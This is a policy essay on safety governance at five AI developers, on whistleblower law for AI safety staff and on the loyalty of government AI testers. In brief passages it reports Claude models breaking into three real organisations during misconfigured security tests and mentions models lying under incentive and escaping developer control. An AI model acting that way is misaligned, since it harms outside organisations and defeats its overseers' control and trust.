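OpenAI has a committee of nonprofit directors that can halt a release, but Anthropic leaves most such decisions to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have disclosed much less about who decides.

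### How Anthropic decides whether to proceed

Under version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers what the models can do, how well the safeguards work, and why the company believes the benefits justify the remaining risk.

Anthropic's specialists draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. Amodei and the officer read the report and the feedback, then make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The procedure does not cover what happens if they disagree. Once they decide, they must promptly send their decision, the report and the feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and elects a majority of the directors.

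This gives the tester from the earlier example a second route to the board. If the Risk Report describes the model's help as "limited", she can object in her feedback, and the directors should receive her objection with the report. But they normally receive both after the two executives have decided. The next Risk Report may also be months away when she finds the pathogen capability four days before a launch. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the policy doesn't clearly require the same steps for that analysis.

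Until July, Anthropic had to share unredacted reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 people, and gives the others a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. It says some information is too sensitive to circulate widely in a fast-growing company. That is reasonable, but it leaves fewer people who could notice that a report had left out something important.

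### The Responsible Scaling Officer

The officer approves relevant decisions to develop or release models and checks that major contracts are consistent with the policy. He must ensure that the work gets enough resources, and he receives reports of policy violations. He interprets the policy where it is unclear and, with the chief executive, proposes changes to it. The board approves those changes after consulting the Trust.

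Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took over the post from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, in October 2024, according to AI Productivity. Anthropic's policy does not name the current officer. An April 2026 review of the policy by thezvi lists the chief science officer among those who can veto a big advance in capabilities, which suggests that Kaplan still held the post then.

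If Kaplan is still the officer, he also leads research. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) describes him as guiding the company's long-term research agenda and overseeing the development of its main models with other senior technical leaders. Like a bank's head of lending who also serves as chief risk officer, he would have to judge the dangers of models he had helped plan.

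Kaplan also has a large financial interest in Anthropic. At the end of September 2026, he held about 242 million shares, which may include some stock options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If a delay lowered the share price by one dollar, his holding would lose about $242 million on paper. Amodei, who makes the decision with him, held about 245 million shares and would face a similar loss.

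There is still a case for giving the job to someone like Kaplan, despite his conflict of interest. He can understand a technical finding without help and can probably spot a weak safety argument faster than an outside director could. Managers would also find it hard to punish him, because he is one of the seven co-founders who jointly control 50.1% of Anthropic's votes on general shareholder matters and have one vote each on how to use them. He has much less reason than an ordinary risk officer to fear losing his job over an unwelcome decision.

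### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

The Trust holds a special class of shares with no claim on profits. These shares let it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors, but it cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. If the trustees thought a launch was reckless, they would have to persuade the directors to stop it or replace enough of them to change the decision. They could hardly do this in four days. The trustees are more likely to influence decisions in advance, because directors know the trustees can remove them. Even then, Anthropic's directors must weigh stockholders' interests in safety decisions, which OpenAI's directors are not allowed to do.

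Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the committee's members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic says Liddell was previously chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors. As the head of a drug company, Narasimhan knows how to make decisions based on safety trials, but neither man has built his career in AI research. It is unclear whether the committee can halt a release.

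In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus, thezvi concluded that the founders can overrule the Trust if they act with the employees. He thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. He expects it to run the company after the founders' special share eventually expires.

Anthropic's board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report if a marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to proceed. This is Anthropic's term for the argument that a model adds relatively little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks.

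Suppose Anthropic's tester finds that the new model gives substantial help with a pathogen. Amodei and the officer need the Trust's approval if they reply that a rival's model already gives the same help, but can decide alone if they reply that Anthropic's filters will block nearly all such requests. The rule covers an argument that any company in a race will find tempting, though it also gives executives a reason to present their case in other terms. The policy does not specify who decides whether the argument about rivals played a "major role".

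Version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, gave the Trust more influence over external reviews, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). The Trust can request a review of all or part of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the trustees regularly. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individual reviewers may not have close personal relationships with anyone there.

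These are strong protections for the reviewers' independence, but the reviews may come too late to affect a decision. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. Amodei and the officer have normally approved the report by then. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report, but has not promised this.

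Unless the Trust requests one, Anthropic must arrange an external review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. A model is highly capable if it could roughly double the speed of AI progress. Any one of Amodei, the officer, the board and the Trust can judge the redactions significant, but Anthropic decides whether the model is highly capable.

METR, an outside nonprofit, has publicly questioned the method behind an Anthropic Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

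### The weaker pledge to pause

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, removed the commitment.

Anthropic's main argument is that a pause by one developer might make the world less safe. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, while careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, from what it recommends for the whole industry, such as much stronger security against model theft.

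Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives further reasons. The old policy relied on thresholds, but testers often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, though passing them doesn't prove that it is high. A laboratory trial can provide better evidence, but more powerful models are available before it ends. Anthropic also found that governments had acted slowly, and that it might not be able to build some of the strongest safeguards alone.

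Another reason, which bears directly on safety staff, is that Anthropic had an incentive not to find that a model had crossed a high threshold, because that finding could have forced it to adopt very costly safeguards or pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report this as part of Anthropic's justification and largely accept its reasoning. They also point out that the old pledge was weaker than many people believed, because a footnote would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones.

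Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for that impression. He believes the changes are right and that some of the old requirements distorted the company's safety work.

Critics reply that the change does harm even if Anthropic's reasons are good. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep the promise. But he argues that people had relied on the promise, and that breaking it makes future agreements between AI companies and governments harder. Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They were still more positive about the new policy than they had expected, mainly because the Risk Reports disclose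 more, though Anthropic still largely judges its own progress.

Anthropic has kept two narrower commitments to delay, both limited to highly capable models. It will delay if it clearly leads its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only while it believes its lead is significant. It will also delay if every relevant competitor has strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs. In other cases, it can choose whether to pause.

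These commitments may soon matter. Anthropic activated part of its policy in November 2026, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Financial Times report. If this means a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research, Anthropic would count that model as highly capable.

### An officer without the old pledge

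Under the old policy, an officer who wanted to delay a model could say that the rules required it. Amodei would then have had to satisfy the rules, invoke the footnote or ask the board to change the policy. Like a licensed engineer who refuses to sign an unsafe plan, the officer would not have been relying only on personal opinion.

The officer still has to approve relevant decisions, so he keeps his formal power. But if he refuses now, he will usually have to defend his own judgment that the risk is too high. Amodei can reply that a delay would help a less careful rival, which is a legitimate argument under the policy. An officer who shares that view may never want to refuse.

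Testers may, however, find it easier to be honest under the new policy, because a manager has less reason to press them to write "limited" when writing "substantial" no longer risks stopping the company. The company could then learn more about its risks but act on them less often. As an invented example, suppose testers used to report half of dangerous results in full, and 80% of full reports led to a delay. The company would have delayed after 40% of dangerous results. If testers now report 90% of such results in full but only 30% of those reports lead to a delay, the company would delay after 27%. The new policy would produce more delays than the old one only if at least 45% of full reports led to one.

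The officer also helps write the rules he applies. Anthropic changed its definition of the threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July version, a model does not cross the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown in progress that has other causes. Anthropic explains, plausibly, that the threshold should capture a dramatic acceleration, and it concedes that this idea has been hard to define. But an officer with founder's equity helped propose a change that affects when the company must seek an external review or consider a delay.

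The law gives the officer little added support. Anthropic uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet legal requirements. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin says that this framework has no binding provisions on models the company uses only internally.

### Anthropic's pauses in August 2026

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). On 31 August, the company wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations. It also said it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models are trained, for several weeks.

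Anthropic does not appear to have said who ordered these pauses. If the officer insisted on them against Amodei's wishes, they would be good evidence that the officer has kept real power without the old pledge. If Amodei ordered them after the public disclosure, they would be better evidence of his own caution or concern for the company's reputation. Amodei has also cited a delay to Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models, as an example of the company making a sacrifice for safety.

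Commercial pressure may make a longer pause less likely. As thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to automate AI research. He also concludes that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators (outside assessors with continuing access) even if its rivals do not, but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too. The prospectus does warn investors that Anthropic may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose.

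### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a safety case when a model reaches a critical capability level, the company's term for the point at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Under the February 2025 version, the company could make such a model generally available only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" found the safety case adequate. A September 2025 revision extended safety case reviews to some large-scale internal uses.

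The February version names three councils that might review the company's response to a dangerous capability. Shane Legg, Google DeepMind's co-founder and chief AGI scientist, was leading one of them, the AGI Safety Council, in 2025. The chief operating officer co-chaired another, the Responsibility and Safety Council. These people are senior enough to stop a model, but they also help run the company that wants to release it.

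The framework does not say which council decides if they disagree, or whether a tester can take a finding directly to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It also does not say who sets the pay of the staff who write and check the safety cases.

### Meta

In its February 2025 *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta divided risk into three levels. It would release models at the moderate level, hold back those at the high level and stop developing those at the critical level. Research and product teams would review the remaining risk, with other experts where needed. A leadership team would then ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release.

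Meta did not name the members of this leadership team in the framework or give safety staff a separate route to the board. Product teams take part in the review, so some reviewers may have reasons to want a launch. Meta wrote the framework before it introduced its Muse models in April 2026 and may have changed its procedure since.

In September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, so he had a reason to present Meta as careful. The delay is still evidence that Meta will sometimes accept a later launch. It would be more informative about the independence of Meta's safety staff if the public knew who raised the concerns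 and whether Zuckerberg at first resisted them.

### xAI

Elon Musk's company xAI relies more on numerical limits. Its August 2025 *Risk Management Framework* required a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, such as requests for help with biological weapons. It also required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether a model lies when it has an incentive to.

A manager would find it harder to soften a number than a word like "substantial". But xAI chose the tests and the limits itself, and a model could pass the second test while lying in 49% of cases. The framework provides for risk owners, employees who are each responsible for an area such as cyberattacks or loss of control. It does not clearly identify who gives final approval for a release, who the risk owners report to, or whether they can overrule Musk.

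### The five companies compared

The table describes formal arrangements, which may differ from what happens in practice. "Unknown" means the answer is unclear from the public documents discussed above. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are based on their 2025 frameworks.

| Company | Appointment and dismissal | Pay and financial ties | Access to information | Publication | Duty to act on a finding |
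|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The safety committee's members are nonprofit directors; most nonprofit directors also sit on the company's board | Several directors have commercial ties; committee members' pay unknown | The committee's chair can attend company board meetings and see board papers; no known staff of its own | The company must report yearly on its mission but largely chooses the contents | The committee can halt a release; the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations |
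| Anthropic | The Trust elects most directors; who can dismiss the Responsible Scaling Officer is unknown | The last known officer holds about 242 million shares; trustees have no financial stake | The board and the Trust receive Risk Reports and internal feedback | Redacted Risk Reports every three to six months; external reviewers can publish criticism | The chief executive and the officer decide; the board and the Trust must approve if marginal risk plays a major role |
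| Google DeepMind | Senior executives led two of the councils in 2025; rules for choosing members unknown | Unknown | A governance body reviews safety cases; direct access to Alphabet's board unknown | Safety staff's right to publish unknown | A governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release |
| Meta | A leadership team approves releases; members unknown | Unknown | Research and product teams review the risk; direct access to the board unknown | Safety staff's right to publish unknown | No release at high risk; development stops at critical risk |
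| xAI | Risk owners cover particular dangers; who appoints or dismisses them is unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Safety staff's right to publish unknown | Models must meet numerical limits; final approver unknown |

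## What protects employees who report safety concerns?

An employee who thinks managers have bypassed a safety procedure can report it to someone with the power to act, but she may lose her job or her shares for doing so. Until 2024, OpenAI's contracts added to that risk, even for former employees.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing vested shares, which employees normally regard as their own. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements.

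Non-disparagement agreements go further than ordinary confidentiality agreements, which protect particular information, such as how a company trains its models. A former tester could break a non-disparagement agreement by writing that the company is careless, even if she revealed no secrets.

In 2024, whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, about OpenAI's agreements with staff. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's approval before disclosing information to federal agencies and to give up any payment for whistleblowing. Luskin (2025) reports in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements.

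In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to drop non-disparagement terms that cover risks, support open criticism, and let staff report anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to punish people who go public after other routes have failed, though they accepted that whistleblowers should avoid revealing confidential information unnecessarily. *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025) points out that such commitments are hard to enforce if they are voluntary.

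### Dangers that break no law

The signatories also complained that ordinary whistleblower law did not help them. It mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers they feared came from legal ones.

Federal law protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law. It gives no such general protection to employees of private companies. New York's general labour law does protect them, even if the serious danger they report is to only one person, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

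Legislators can close this gap by protecting employees who report dangers that break no law. They can also require companies to follow their own safety frameworks, so that an employee who reports a breach is reporting an illegal act. California did both in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025.

### The law in late 2026

| Law | People it protects | What they may report | Who may receive the report | Main remedies |
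|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and general labour law | Employees; only some safety staff for lawful dangers | Illegal acts, including breaches of SB 53; catastrophic risks | Managers, internal investigators, the attorney general, federal authorities | Damages, court orders, legal fees |
| New York's general labour law | Current and former employees, some contractors | Illegal acts; substantial and specific dangers | Supervisors, public bodies | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |
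| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors and others with a work connection | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The employer, public authorities; the public in limited cases | Set by each member state |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Current and former employees, contractors | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses, poor responses to specific dangers | The employer, regulators, the US attorney general, Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay |

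Under SB 53, only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are protected when they report a danger that breaks no law. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this group probably includes most people whose work relates to AI safety, but a court may have to decide.

The danger must also be catastrophic, which SB 53 defines as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute in one of the ways the law lists, such as by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A cyberattack that a human directs does not count, however large. A tester who thinks a model gives "substantial" help with a pathogen might therefore lose her protection if a court agreed with her manager that the help was "limited".

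SB 53 does not protect contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the removal of contractors among the changes to the bill.

The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, a small sum for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. An employee's own lawsuit could cost it much more. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

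This rule matters because a company can usually give another reason for a dismissal. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues write that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation. Under SB 53, the company would have to prove its account only if her report was protected, and child-safety concerns may not meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk.

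SB 53 also bars companies from using contracts to prevent protected disclosures, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). An agreement like OpenAI's old one could not prevent a tester from reporting to the attorney general, but it might still discourage her from talking to a newspaper.

In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive has applied to reports about the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It covers only breaches of EU law, but ignoring a danger may itself be a breach, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to a developer report anonymously to the AI Office. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office confirms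 receipt within seven working days and normally gives feedback within three months. A tester in San Francisco could probably use the tool, but she might struggle to use European law against an American employer that dismissed her.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, does not appear to have its own whistleblower section. The state's general whistleblower law should still protect employees who report breaches of the act.

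Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with support from both parties. The bill would let an employee complain to the Labor Department and then sue in federal court if the department did not act, according to congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. It would also bar employers from making staff sign these rights away.

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the new session begins in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

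Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that includes whistleblower protection. But the bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Many employees in California are protected only because breaking those state rules is illegal. They could lose that protection if a federal law replaced the rules without providing an equivalent.

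### What the companies promise

In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published AI companies' answers to questions about their whistleblowing policies. The Chinese developer Z.ai declined to answer these questions, and Meta does not appear in the results. The table gives the other companies' main answers.

| Company | Who can receive a report | Covers safety concerns that break no specific policy? | Anonymous reporting | Deadline for a final outcome |
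|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Directors, a compliance or risk officer, lawyers, human resources, an outside party, public authorities | Yes | Yes, with technical protection | None |
| Anthropic | No answer | Yes | Yes, with technical protection | No answer |
| Google DeepMind | The same as OpenAI, plus an ethics officer | Yes | Yes, with technical protection | 90 days |
| xAI | Managers, lawyers, human resources, public authorities | No | Yes, without specified technical protection | None |

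All four companies claimed that their whistleblowing staff could investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. If so, these staff have more formal independence than most model testers. But these are the companies' own accounts, and Anthropic and xAI had not published their policies. At xAI, the legal or compliance department runs the whistleblowing system. Its lawyers work for the company, so an employee might reasonably hesitate to tell them that the company's leaders had broken the law.

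OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind said their policies set out penalties for people who retaliate, but xAI's policy does not. Anthropic said its contracts contained no terms that could deter people from disclosing safety concerns. OpenAI and Google DeepMind said theirs could limit public disclosure but not reports inside the company or to regulators. OpenAI had also kept non-disparagement terms in a few cases where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other.

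In response to a question that mentioned both journalists and regulators, OpenAI claimed to give broad protection to people who report outside the company. But its explanation referred only to government agencies, so its policy may not protect an employee who speaks to a reporter.

At Anthropic, an employee who thinks a release broke the Responsible Scaling Policy may have to report it to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approved the release. Versions of the policy from 2024 and 2025 let staff report anonymously and required complaints about the officer's own conduct to go to directors. The second protection works only if someone recognises that a complaint is about the officer. A report that "the biology tests were incomplete" could be read as a complaint about the testers and go to the officer instead.

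### Reporting a breach before a launch

Suppose a large AI developer in California has a safety framework that requires it to test the finished model for biological dangers before approving a release. Managers approve a release based on tests of an earlier version. Four days before the launch, a tester thinks the managers have violated the framework.

An employee who believes her company has broken its safety framework could start by reporting it internally. California law protects her if she tells her manager or someone with authority to investigate, because breaking the framework would violate SB 53. She only needs reasonable cause to believe the company broke it, so she should still be protected if the framework turns out to contain an exception she reasonably missed.

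SB 53 requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous channel for reporting concerns. But if only five people know which model version the company tested, managers may guess who complained about it, and the law does not explicitly forbid them from trying to find out. The channel may also be too slow for concerns about an upcoming launch. The company must update the employee monthly and share reports with its directors at least quarterly, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. It does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. The company could follow these rules and still launch the model before the board learns of the concern, so the employee would do better to contact a director directly if company policy allows this.

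Her second option is to report to the state's attorney general. The law protects her from retaliation here too, but it does not require his office to keep her identity confidential. The company could face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its framework. Her report may not stop a launch in four days, since he would probably need a court order to block it.

The Institute for Law & AI doubted that the attorney general could do much about a danger that broke no law. His lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack suggests he is willing to use older laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, though no court has yet ruled on his claims. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. An employee's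 report could be very useful to an investigator in that position, but he filed the lawsuit four months after the attack.

Her third option is to go to a newspaper, which could publish the story before the launch and might embarrass the company into a delay. But SB 53 does not explicitly protect her if she goes public, and the company could dismiss her and sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. She could reduce the danger to the public by revealing only that a required test was missing, but even that might be confidential. In the EU, she could be protected if the authorities had failed to act on her report or the danger was imminent.

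If she were a contractor, California's whistleblower law would probably not protect her on any of these routes.

### The case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to restrict what safety staff disclose. A full account of how a model helped with a pathogen could teach someone else to get the same help. Details of a model's design could help a rival copy it or help attackers avoid its monitoring. An employee may also misunderstand a test and publicly make false accusations against colleagues, who have no easy way to clear their names.

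Companies also need to be able to trust staff with dangerous information. After dismissing three safety researchers in October 2026, OpenAI said its work required a high degree of trust and that it forgave good-faith mistakes. It said many of its researchers worked productively with outside safety organisations, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Leaks can cause safety staff to lose the access they need to find problems.

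These are strong reasons to control the details of a finding, but weaker reasons to stop an employee from telling a regulator that a problem exists. A tester can report that a model gave dangerous help without repeating what the model said to do. The attorney general also has less reason than a newspaper to publish the details.

Companies can protect secrets and still tell staff exactly which rule they broke. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, says OpenAI gave him no examples of what he had done wrong and put nothing in writing, The Indian Express reported. Without written reasons, an employee finds it harder to prove that the company's explanation is false. The three researchers also say they discussed their outside contacts with directors and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI may have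 evidence it cannot publish, but it could show it to an independent person both sides accept.

### Do staff know about these channels and use them?

There is little public evidence on how many reports safety staff make or how many change a decision. The Future of Life Institute asked companies about their policies but not about these outcomes. California requires developers to tell safety staff about their rights under SB 53, so those staff should at least know that a reporting channel exists. They may still not trust it, just as some Boeing staff feared the consequences of reporting that they had been pressured.

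In 2024 a Microsoft engineer told the company's board and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that an image generator was producing violent and sexual content. According to Cortese and colleagues, Microsoft allegedly kept marketing it without significant changes. But the public mostly hears about cases in which reporting failed. If a manager fixes a problem after an anonymous report, outsiders may never learn of it.

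Evidence from other industries suggests that whistleblowers can provide a lot of information. Luskin writes that their tips accounted for nearly $53 billion, or about 70%, of the money the US government recovered in civil fraud cases from 1987 to 2023. However, American fraud law can pay whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers, while SB 53 offers them no reward. Fraud also leaves invoices and payments that a court can examine years later, whereas an AI tester may have only a disputed test result and a few days before launch.

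From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymized yearly summary of the reports he has reviewed from AI companies' safety staff. A low number of reports could mean that staff have few serious concerns, that companies resolve them internally, or that people are afraid to report. To tell these explanations apart, someone would also have to ask staff in confidence whether they had seen something they decided not to report.

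## Do government AI officials owe loyalty to the government of the day?

A company tester who reports a danger to the government relies on officials to assess it honestly. But those officials work for a government that may prefer a mild report if it has promised growth from AI or buys military software from a developer. They then have to decide what they owe to the government of the day (the elected administration in office), as distinct from the state, the constitution or the public.

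### British, American and European doctrine

Britain has the strongest doctrine of service to the government of the day. In 1985 a jury acquitted Clive Ponting, a defence official who had sent an MP documents about the sinking of the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano* because he believed ministers were misleading Parliament. Two weeks later Robert Armstrong, the head of the civil service, issued guidance that became known as the Armstrong Memorandum. He wrote that civil servants serve the Crown, that for practical purposes the Crown means the government of the day, and that the civil service has no constitutional personality of its own. An official who objects to an instruction can take the matter to the top of the department, but must then carry out the instruction or resign, and keep the government's confidences either way.

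The Civil Service Code, which has had a statutory basis since 2010, keeps this duty but limits what ministers can ask for. Civil servants must not frustrate a policy once ministers have decided on it. They must also present the facts accurately, take account of inconvenient ones, and serve governments of different parties equally well. An official whose manager asks her to break the Code can complain to the independent Civil Service Commission. If that fails and she still cannot carry out the instruction, she has to resign.

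American officials swear to support and defend the Constitution and to discharge their duties faithfully. They do not swear loyalty to the president. The oath gives an official a reason to refuse an unlawful order, but no general licence to resist policies she dislikes. The Government Accountability Project's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit against the Trump administration, describes how Congress gradually protected officials from political dismissal. In 1883 Congress required merit hiring for about a tenth of federal posts, and in 1912 it required a cause for dismissal. After abuses under President Nixon, it passed the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978. A Senate committee explained then that employees had no right to be incompetent and that "a manager has no right to hire political bed fellows".

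EU officials owe their loyalty to the Union. Under Article 11 of the Staff Regulations, they must act solely in its interests, take no instructions from any government or company, and work objectively and impartially. This protects testers at the AI Office better against pressure from the French or German government than against pressure from their own superiors in the European Commission. Under Article 21a, an official who thinks an order is irregular can ask for the order in writing and refer it one level higher. If the higher official confirms it in writing, the official who questioned it must obey unless the order is manifestly illegal or breaches safety standards.

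Suppose a government tester finds that a model gives substantial help with a pathogen, and a superior with no new evidence orders her to describe the help as "limited". In London the order would break the Civil Service Code, so she could take it to the Civil Service Commission. In Brussels she could ask for the order in writing, and her superior might then drop it, since few managers would want to sign one. In Washington, whistleblower law protects most federal employees who refuse to break a law. Since 2012 it has also protected some who reveal the censorship of research or technical information, for instance if the censorship would create a substantial and specific danger to public safety.

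### The democratic case for obedience

Voters can remove a president or a minister but not an official who tests AI models. A government has to weigh a model's dangers against its medical uses, its effect on jobs and the country's military position, and a tester is an expert only on the dangers. If she could block a policy by refusing to help with it or by slanting her reports, she would have power that nobody elected her to hold. She may also be more worried about the dangers than most people are, because people who are especially worried about AI are more likely to choose this work.

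President Trump makes a version of this argument in his executive order of 3 June, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026). He calls the power to remove staff in policy-influencing posts for misconduct or poor performance "essential to protecting democratic self-government by an elected President". He also cites figures showing that barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believe they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and only a quarter for seriously poor performance. Voters gain little by electing someone who promises a policy if officials can ignore it without consequences.

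But this argument does not require an official to change a finding. Winning an election gives a government the authority to decide how much risk the country should accept, but not to misstate how many of forty trials succeeded. Legislators and voters can hold elected leaders accountable for their decisions only if they know what the leaders knew. A minister who orders a false finding therefore weakens the accountability that entitles him to obedience. Ponting's defenders could make the same point about the *Belgrano*, since Parliament could hardly judge ministers on an inaccurate account.

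### Where policy ends and a finding begins

This distinction is easy to apply when someone orders a tester to change a number, but harder to apply when the dispute is over how to describe a result. Whether three successes in forty trials amount to "substantial" help depends partly on how much danger people will tolerate, and elected leaders have a fair claim to decide that. They can do so by setting a threshold before the test. If they raise it after seeing the result, the report should give both thresholds and the date of the change.

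Leaders can also decide what to test, because no testing body has the staff to test everything. A minister might tell testers to concentrate on cyberattacks and drop their work on biology. The testers should obey, but the public could easily mistake the lack of biology tests for evidence of safety. If the minister later announced that government testers had found no serious danger, he would mislead people without altering any report. Testers can guard against this by listing in every report the dangers they did not examine.

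Adam Kalkstein, a climate scientist, is suing West Point, the US Army's academy, over an instruction of this kind. He alleges that the academy ordered its faculty to remove references to human causes of climate change from their courses. He complied, but told a meeting that the order required professors to conceal scientific truth, according to Legal 500's *West Point Prof's Suit Tests Public Employee Speech Limits* (2026). He says the academy later declined to renew his employment. If his allegations are true, the academy did more than decide how much time to spend on a subject, because students would have learned about climate change without its main cause. A report that described every test of an AI model except the one that went badly would mislead readers in the same way.

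Classification is more difficult because secrecy can protect both the public and the government's reputation. A full account of how a model helped with a pathogen should stay secret. President Obama's 2009 order on classified information forbids officials to classify anything to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, but the same document may be both dangerous and embarrassing. Testers could classify the method and publish only that the model had crossed a threshold. Attackers might still learn from this which model to try, so a short delay in publishing while the company fixes the problem could be justified. Members of the relevant congressional committees could read the full report in the meantime and check that the secrecy was necessary.

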